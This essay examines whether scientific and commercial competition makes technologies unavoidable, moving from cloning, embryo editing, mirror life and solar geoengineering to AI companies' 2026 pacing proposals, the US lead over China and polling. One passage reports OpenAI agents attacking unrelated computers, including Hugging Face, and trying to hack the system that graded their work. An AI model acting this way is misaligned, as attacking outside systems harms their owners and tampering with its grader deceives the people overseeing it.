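Animal cloning has become a business where the law allows it and buyers tolerate failures. Companies clone pets, cattle and polo ponies, often for tens of thousands of dollars. This suggests that human cloning did not stop merely because the technique was useless. But the trade is small, and the case fits what Barnett and colleagues concede, that cloning offers no country an advantage for decades.

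### Heritable genome editing

Editing the DNA of an embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, and the child can pass the change on. In 2015, a UNESCO bioethics panel opposed any edits that descendants would inherit, arguing that they would endanger human equality and bring back eugenics (UN News, 2015). The same year, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

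In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor, because only the twins' father had HIV, and clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural variant known to protect people from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

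China punished the man who had given it a lead in a striking new technology, and other governments did not try to catch up. This is not what we would expect from Haldane's argument from nationalism. When the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, Russia's health ministry called it premature. A committee advising the World Health Organization (WHO) judged that any clinical use would be "irresponsible at this time", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing*. The Center wanted the committee to go further and endorse a moratorium. As far as anyone knows, no more edited children have been born.

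According to the theory of selection, one adopter is enough to force the others to follow. Altering a gene in three children did not force anyone to follow, because it threatened no other country and took no customers from other clinics.

Most families at risk can also create several embryos and implant one without the disease, instead of editing. If both parents carry one copy of a faulty recessive gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. With five embryos, the chance that all of them have it is (1/4)⁵, about one in a thousand. Editing is necessary only when no healthy embryo is likely, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis themselves. Such couples are rare, so a company that wants a large market would probably have to offer something more, such as protection against common diseases or improved traits.

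Fortune (2025) reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company founded that year, had raised $30 million in private funding to study embryo editing, although about 70 countries ban the practice or block it by restricting funds. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, a founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive was looking at other jurisdictions because of the American restrictions. A reporter told KQED that executives had privately spoken of a couple who were interested in taking part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called that inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term before it had done enough preclinical research.

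In May 2025 several professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. By September 2026 a second company, Origin Genomics, was testing its methods on cells in New York. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* that the company's founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks.

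So far these companies have kept to the rules by doing only research that involves no pregnancy. The limit on births has held since 2019, but investors have put money into the work despite the limit on funding.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks almost exclusively, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems, viruses and most antibiotics recognise their targets partly by shape, so they might not work against it. Some bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version might spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

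Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that none should be created unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life and then decided against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and several American funders have said they will not support such work. Researchers who had entered synthetic biology to rebuild life said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they did not call for bans often or lightly.

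They gave up a project that might have made their names, but they sacrificed much less profit than prestige. Mirror molecules could be used to make longer-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria might one day manufacture the molecules cheaply. But WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says chemists may be able to make enough of them without living cells. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* identifies no beneficial use for the bacteria and recommends that work on the molecules continue.

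David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror life is as dangerous as others believe. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant natural germs to be the greater threat. If he is right, the ban prevents a smaller disaster than its supporters believe, but it still gives up little.

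It is hard to decide where research that could lead to a mirror cell should stop. Von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long, and the mirror ribosome is a good test of that claim. Ribosomes assemble proteins in cells. A mirror version would make drug research easier, but it would also supply one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell. BBC Science Focus found scientists divided over whether to build a mirror ribosome. Sebastian Oehm, a founder of a company that works on mirror proteins, thinks the line should lie well short of a living cell, so that a small breach would do no harm. At a debate described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping global rules.

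The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, forbids federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work could lose federal funding for up to five years. But in most cases the policy does not restrict purely computational design, and it only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures. It acknowledges that banning the work for everyone in the United States would require a new law.

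No country had passed such a law by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy. The article also illustrates the harm of overly broad limits. About half of the 40 projects that American agencies suspended in 2025 as dangerous pathogen research concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders, to prepare for stronger government action. Writing for Think Global Health, some of the scientists behind the original warning said that self-restraint would not be enough, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker once the technology was feasible.

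The ban on mirror life has not yet faced a real test. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years. Until then, nobody has to turn down a working product, and no rival can gain a visible lead. That makes agreement easy now, and it is a reason not to wait, because a company or an army with a nearly finished mirror cell would have much more to lose.

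### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so.

Harvard scientists planned a small experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to two kilograms of particles such as chalk and measure how they behaved. The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, would have released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and environmental groups objected, and the project's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024, although no government had forbidden it. The experiment would not have cooled the planet, so the scientists gave up only the data it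 would have produced.

Others carried on with private money. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide in Mexico and began selling "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban in response, and the company moved its launches to the United States. Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in October 2025, several times what most university programmes have had. Public money also returned when a British research agency announced £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including small outdoor tests. Tennessee and Florida have outlawed geoengineering.

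Opposition stopped the most cautious and open project, whose organizers had set up a committee to supervise them, while a company went ahead without asking anyone's permission. A norm enforced by public pressure has the most effect on institutions that care about their reputations.

Rivalry has little to do with solar geoengineering. A country that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals, so it gains no lead over them. A company cannot charge people for shade that falls on everyone, and Stardust's main hope of revenue is government contracts. The danger is that one country might act alone because it is suffering from the heat. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year for its first fifteen years, which dozens of governments could afford. If solar geoengineering proves hard to avoid, it will probably be because it is cheap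 and the climate is getting worse.

### Did norms hold, or was there too little to gain?

| Technology | Who could attempt it | Could they hide it? | Other ways to get the benefit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories in 1974 | With difficulty | None | Paused for months, then continued under rules |
| Human cloning | Many clinics, at great risk to patients | For some years | Other fertility treatment | No proven case |
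| Embryo editing | Many clinics with skilled gene editors | Until someone talked | Embryo screening, for most families | Three known children by 2019 |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Probably | Chemical synthesis of mirror molecules | Untested |
| Solar geoengineering | Dozens of governments | Not at full scale | Cutting emissions, more slowly | Tiny releases |

On one reading, these cases show that norms can restrain science under capitalism. Thousands of fertility clinics handle human embryos, many in countries with weak enforcement, and some wealthy people would surely pay to be cloned. The norm against creating gene-edited babies remained in place after one scientist broke it and went to prison.

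A sceptic would answer that none of these limits denied anyone a large profit. The recombinant DNA pause ended before the industry existed. The 14-day rule was easy to keep while embryos in culture died before then anyway. IVF, which had millions of willing customers, spread despite religious opposition and a lack of public money in the United States. On this view, Haldane was right about profitable research, and restraint is common only where it prevents little work that would otherwise happen.

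The sceptic explains the timing better but treats a technology's value as fixed, and in civil science a norm can help keep that value low. Human cloning is dangerous partly because nobody has practised it, and nobody has practised it because a doctor who tried could lose a licence or go to prison. Investors also stay away from a product that no clinic may sell. An early ban can therefore keep a technology from becoming good enough to tempt people, while a later ban has to take a working product away from its customers. Heninger describes the same effect in suggesting that a paused field loses money and talent.

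This protection is incomplete because related work continues. Animal breeders improve cloning, and doctors who use gene editing to treat adults make the tools safer for embryos too. Mirror life may become easier to create as chemists make larger mirror molecules and biologists learn to build ordinary cells from scratch.

A norm that relies on exposure works better against businesses than against armies. He Jiankui hid his work until the twins were born, but he wanted credit for it and had prepared a publicity campaign. A company that sells edited embryos has to find customers, and the children will have doctors and relatives, any of whom could expose it. Someone who wanted mirror bacteria as a weapon would need neither customers nor fame, so the norm would offer much less protection.

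Embryo editing will probably be the first technology to show which of the two readings is right. Suppose a company shows that editing is reasonably safe and one small country licenses it. If the sceptic is right, patients will travel there, and other governments will allow editing too as their own clinics lose business. If norms matter more, most governments will keep their bans even though their citizens can buy the treatment abroad.

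## AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, is an unfinished test of the competition thesis. The leading companies began to call for a slower pace only in the summer of 2026. Each of them benefits if its rivals believe the call and slow down, so their promises are weaker evidence than what they have given up.

### Calls to slow down

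In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. In May, Google said it was already training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he incorporated an AI company, xAI, which released its first model in November.

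The letter failed partly because of rivalry, but also because some of the people who ignored it saw no point in stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models then had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

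Anthropic dropped a promise of unilateral restraint for the reason that the competition thesis gives. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It gave up that promise in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

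In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

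Although none of the signatories promised to slow down, their statement is useful evidence of how people inside the race see it. They want the option of slowing down together and do not expect anyone to do it alone, which suggests an assurance game. But people who blame competition are also excusing their own conduct, so their word alone is not a reliable guide to how strong the pressure is.

That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei gave this incident, and the growing use of AI to build better AI, as his two reasons for publishing his essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

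1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how quickly rivals endorsed the essay. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Donald Trump on AI, answered that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for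 regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The government's response came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page document provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only a start. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

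In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on rivalry. Amodei would still have the other two if Anthropic had no competitors, just as Haldane's owners and voters would still have wanted research without rival nations.

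### What the companies did

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In Amodei's plan, the evaluators have offices, access badges and company laptops. They do not slow research, but their presence could make a later promise to slow down believable. The game models suggest that rivals find it much easier to hold back when they can check on each other.

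Anthropic also put off training its next model for at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no security incident forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

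Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. The evaluators should be able to settle the question if they have the access that Amodei describes.

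As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This unilateral restraint partly meets Sacks's dare. But Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic has adopted alone is only about a fifth as long as the one it would accept if every company had to wait.

OpenAI has lost time too, mostly because of accidents. Parrack (2026) writes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Altman also postponed selling shares to the public, saying that OpenAI had too much safety work to do. But Basu reports that the company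 was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at about the same time, so the postponement is weak evidence that it meant to grow more slowly.

Some companies have withheld a model, or some of its capabilities, after learning how to build it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. According to a caption in Zimmermann (2026), *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, the US government later placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them once the company had added safeguards. The government thus briefly restricted one of its own leading companies during a technology race.

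The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although this lowered the model's test score. Moonshot publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so somebody could try to train the missing skills back in. Still, the decision is evidence against the assumption that Chinese companies will never give up capability for safety.

### How much delay the measures buy

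Several writers have estimated the effect of these measures using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model describes how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) consider Anthropic's steps and the law that Amodei wants. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make its models more capable.

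| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Anthropic is doing it | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic is trying it | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei proposes it as law | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 126 days to superintelligence (for a 60-day wait) |
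| Cap capability research at 15% of computing power | Larsen and Dean propose it | About a year to the rapid acceleration they fear |

The late training run has little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. The estimates for waiting periods assume that a company follows the rule throughout the acceleration, which Anthropic has not promised to do. They also come from a single model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of days.

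If the estimates are roughly right, companies lost little from the steps they took alone, and those steps caused only short delays. We would expect this if the competition thesis were true, although the thesis does not predict that companies would take such steps at all.

AI progress showed no sign of slowing by early December. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a graph of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the graph shows a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

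This does not show that pacing has failed. Most of that period came before Amodei's first essay, and the training run Anthropic delayed will not begin until January, so any effect of pacing on released models should appear in 2027.

Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross these limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Larsen and colleagues like the idea but think that companies could cheat, for example by building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limits, but it would be just as useful for research.

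In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in mid-November that nobody knew what pacing would involve. Amodei partly answered this complaint in his second essay, where he outlined a federal law with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The law was still only an outline at the end of November, and until then the states had led American regulation of AI.

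### The lead over China

Under Amodei's plan, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. If they slow down more than that, he argues, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger national security. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks even this limited slowdown concedes too much.

The size of the lead determines how much delay such a plan allows. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, both countries have been progressing at the same rate, and the Americans slow to a fraction *f* of their former speed. The lead then disappears after *L*/(1 − *f*) months. With a six-month lead, they could work at half speed for a year or at three-quarters speed for two years. At either speed, or any other reduced speed, they end up six months behind where they would otherwise have been, a delay equal to their initial lead.

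Amodei says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he hopes that pacing will provide "an extra year or two". If so, the lead alone would provide a year at most. Gaining more time would require a longer lead, American research that advances faster than China's, or China's agreement.

Parrack believes that the United States has the faster underlying rate of progress. By his figures, it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Since researchers cannot split every task among more machines, he estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage makes research only about 1.9 times faster. An American laboratory could then slow to a little over half its full speed and still match its rival's rate of progress indefinitely.

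On these assumptions, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose can be tested in the same way. In their example, an American company spends 64% of its computing power on capability research. If a Chinese rival spent the same share of a total 3.5 times smaller, it would use the equivalent of 18% of the American company's computing power. Under the cap, the American company would use 15% and work about 10% more slowly than its rival, which would take about five years to close a six-month gap.

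Parrack also argues that even if China's models were as good as American ones, the United States could run nine times as many. If China spent half its computing power on research and American companies matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much computing power left for other uses as China would.

The record so far does not fit this picture very well. If American laboratories advanced 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have been growing by months every year. But in July 2026 Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic attributed this to unauthorised distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. Parrack warns that the American lead is illusory if China can steal model weights or copy methods overnight, and he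 thinks pacing would give the laboratories time to improve their security.

However, a country that advances mainly by copying has less to copy when the leader slows down, so it is less likely to overtake. The danger is a rival that catches up by copying and can then advance on its own.

Parrack considers three objections:

- **China might pool its computing power while American companies cannot.** Suppose five American companies shared nine units equally and China put its one unit into a single project. Each American company would still have 1.8 times as much as that project, but its research would be only about a third faster.
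- **Export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down.** This would attack the advantage directly, and there is good reason to worry about it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment, that is about a million chips.
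- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** To run just ahead of a rival, a country has to know where the rival is. Chinese laboratories could conceal their best models, as American ones sometimes do, and a small error could matter a great deal if AI progress is accelerating.

The second and third objections seem stronger, but they are reasons to enforce the controls and watch China closely while slowing down. They do not show that every slowdown would give China the lead.

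It is also unclear how much a lead in AI would matter. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

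### Slowing a rival down

While American companies discussed slowing their own AI development, the US government was slowing Chinese companies by limiting their access to advanced chips. It had restricted chip sales to China for several years, but Chinese companies could still rent the chips in other countries. Late in 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a new export rule, and Nanos and colleagues expect more restrictions to follow. According to the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors.

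The export controls on chips are imposed on China, not chosen by it, so they are not an example of restraint. They may also leak, as Britain's old ban on exporting machinery did. But if they work, competition between states will have held back technology in one of them. The controls also override the interests of Nvidia, a very rich company that would like to sell the chips. Haldane expected profit and national rivalry to protect research together, but here they conflict.

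Congress may go further. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei supports. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and expects a policy between the two.

### An agreement with China

Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, because he believes making superintelligent AI safe will take many extra years and America's lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume work as slowly as it could without losing.

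Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard the problem is. If a year or two of careful work would make the risks very small, as Amodei suggests, American companies might be able to take most of that time without an agreement. If the work takes many years, only an agreement can give them enough time. They also disagree about what a pause would risk. Lifland's version need not be reckless, because a country six months ahead could stop for three months and probably still lead when negotiations ended. Leicht calls halting and then resuming in a worse position a blunder, which would be fair if the talks lasted until the lead was gone.

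Beijing has shown little interest in Amodei's version of an AI slowdown. His September essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, also attacked it, and a Russian state outlet repeated the newspaper's objections in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026).

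These reactions are consistent with what China has said for years. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep others from doing so, and supported an international body for AI governance under the United Nations. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China has therefore accepted common rules in principle but rejected rules that would keep it behind. Chinese official statements are no more reliable as evidence than American ones, but no one has yet tested China's position with an offer that treated the two countries equally.

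In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not sign an agreement that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI development to bring about a mutual deal. Chip controls can serve as such a threat only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for concessions. Permanent controls give China no reason to slow down and a strong reason to build its own chips.

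The United States and China have agreed on one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during a Chinese state visit in September 2026. The hotline doesn't limit research, but it may keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests two months later, but their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

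Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with a deterrent. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage. That would be true only if both sides slowed by about the same amount and could confirm it.

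### Verifying a slowdown

Verification is therefore central to the more ambitious drafts. Lifland recommends one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. Under this draft, published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

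Limits on training are the easier part to verify because training requires large numbers of chips, which need buildings and electricity. But governments track chips badly today, and about a million restricted chips have reached China. A treaty would help somewhat, since both governments would have agreed to a register and inspections, but many chips would already have been deliberately hidden when the register began.

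Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, in about two and a half years, a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. The drafters therefore also have to restrict research on algorithms, but a few people with a modest number of chips can do some of it in secret.

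Larsen and Dean suggest that, even before any treaty, companies could regularly report how they divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, with an independent auditor checking the figures. The same reports could later help governments check each other. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) reviews methods that a country can use alone and others that need its rival's cooperation, and imagines both sides turning to them only after a serious warning. Von Neumann similarly expected bans on technology to come only after an actual disaster.

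### Whether the leading firms would gain

Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable. Companies that compete by spending more on research would all save money by agreeing to spend less, and a limit on everyone's pace would help today's leaders stay ahead. Such an agreement might ordinarily break antitrust law. Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support, and that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without losing commercial advantage. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. Investors evidently did not think the measures would ruin the company, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anything more.

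The companies also had a political motive to propose regulation, since a company that expects to be regulated has good reason to suggest rules it can accept. Berkowitz points out that members of Congress were already demanding action and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

Several of Anthropic's positions are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop most states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more risk. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for every company would restrict the leaders and leave those further behind free to catch up. But Amodei also supports chip controls, which both weaken Chinese competitors and serve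 what he sees as national security, and that position alone doesn't show which motive matters more.

If the charge of capture is true, it weakens the argument that competition makes technological progress unavoidable, at least for firms. If the leading companies would make more money by slowing down together, their desire for profit is a reason to expect them to agree to do so, and the main obstacles are antitrust law, mistrust and foreign rivals.

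## Surveys and mistaken beliefs about rivals

Leaders decide whether to race partly by guessing what their rivals will do, and they can guess wrong. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A technology race can start the same way when the rivals are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

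In the earlier game with disaster risks of 0.3 and 0.4, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is determined to race, it can still hold back, because that leaves an 80% chance that B will too. But if A also believes that even a peaceful B is 20% likely to mistrust it and race out of caution, the chance it gives to B holding back falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and A races. B may reason in the same way. Both then race although neither wanted to, and each takes the other's conduct as proof that it was right. A historian might easily conclude that competition had made the race unavoidable.

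In a prisoner's dilemma, correcting a mistaken belief about the rival would not stop either side from racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) considers the risks of a real AI race and of merely talking as if there were one.

Beliefs can also affect the outcome through voters. People who think nobody can stop a technology have little reason to ask their government to try.

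### What people want and what they expect

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults held this view in February, while 19% thought the pace about right and 2% thought it too slow. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports a late September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Neither question covered what anyone should do about the pace.

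Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked people both what they wanted and what they expected. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", far better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks, and rated arguments for and against developing it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. But 67% expected someone to develop it, and only 23% expected the government or technical obstacles to prevent it.

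Since 64% and 67% add up to 131%, at least 31% of adults must have both rejected development on present terms and expected superhuman AI to arrive. Some may have expected developers to prove it safe first. Some may also have thought that governments could stop it but would not, which is different from thinking it unavoidable. A January Fox News poll came closer to measuring what voters thought was possible. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that voters overwhelmingly thought AI was moving too fast for the government to regulate it properly.

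Among respondents who knew more about current AI, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of those who knew least. They may understand the technology better, or they may have heard more often that nobody can stop it.

When pollsters mention China, the results depend heavily on the wording. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes one by the firm Change Research. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a third, by Politico.

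| Report | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | Registered voters, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
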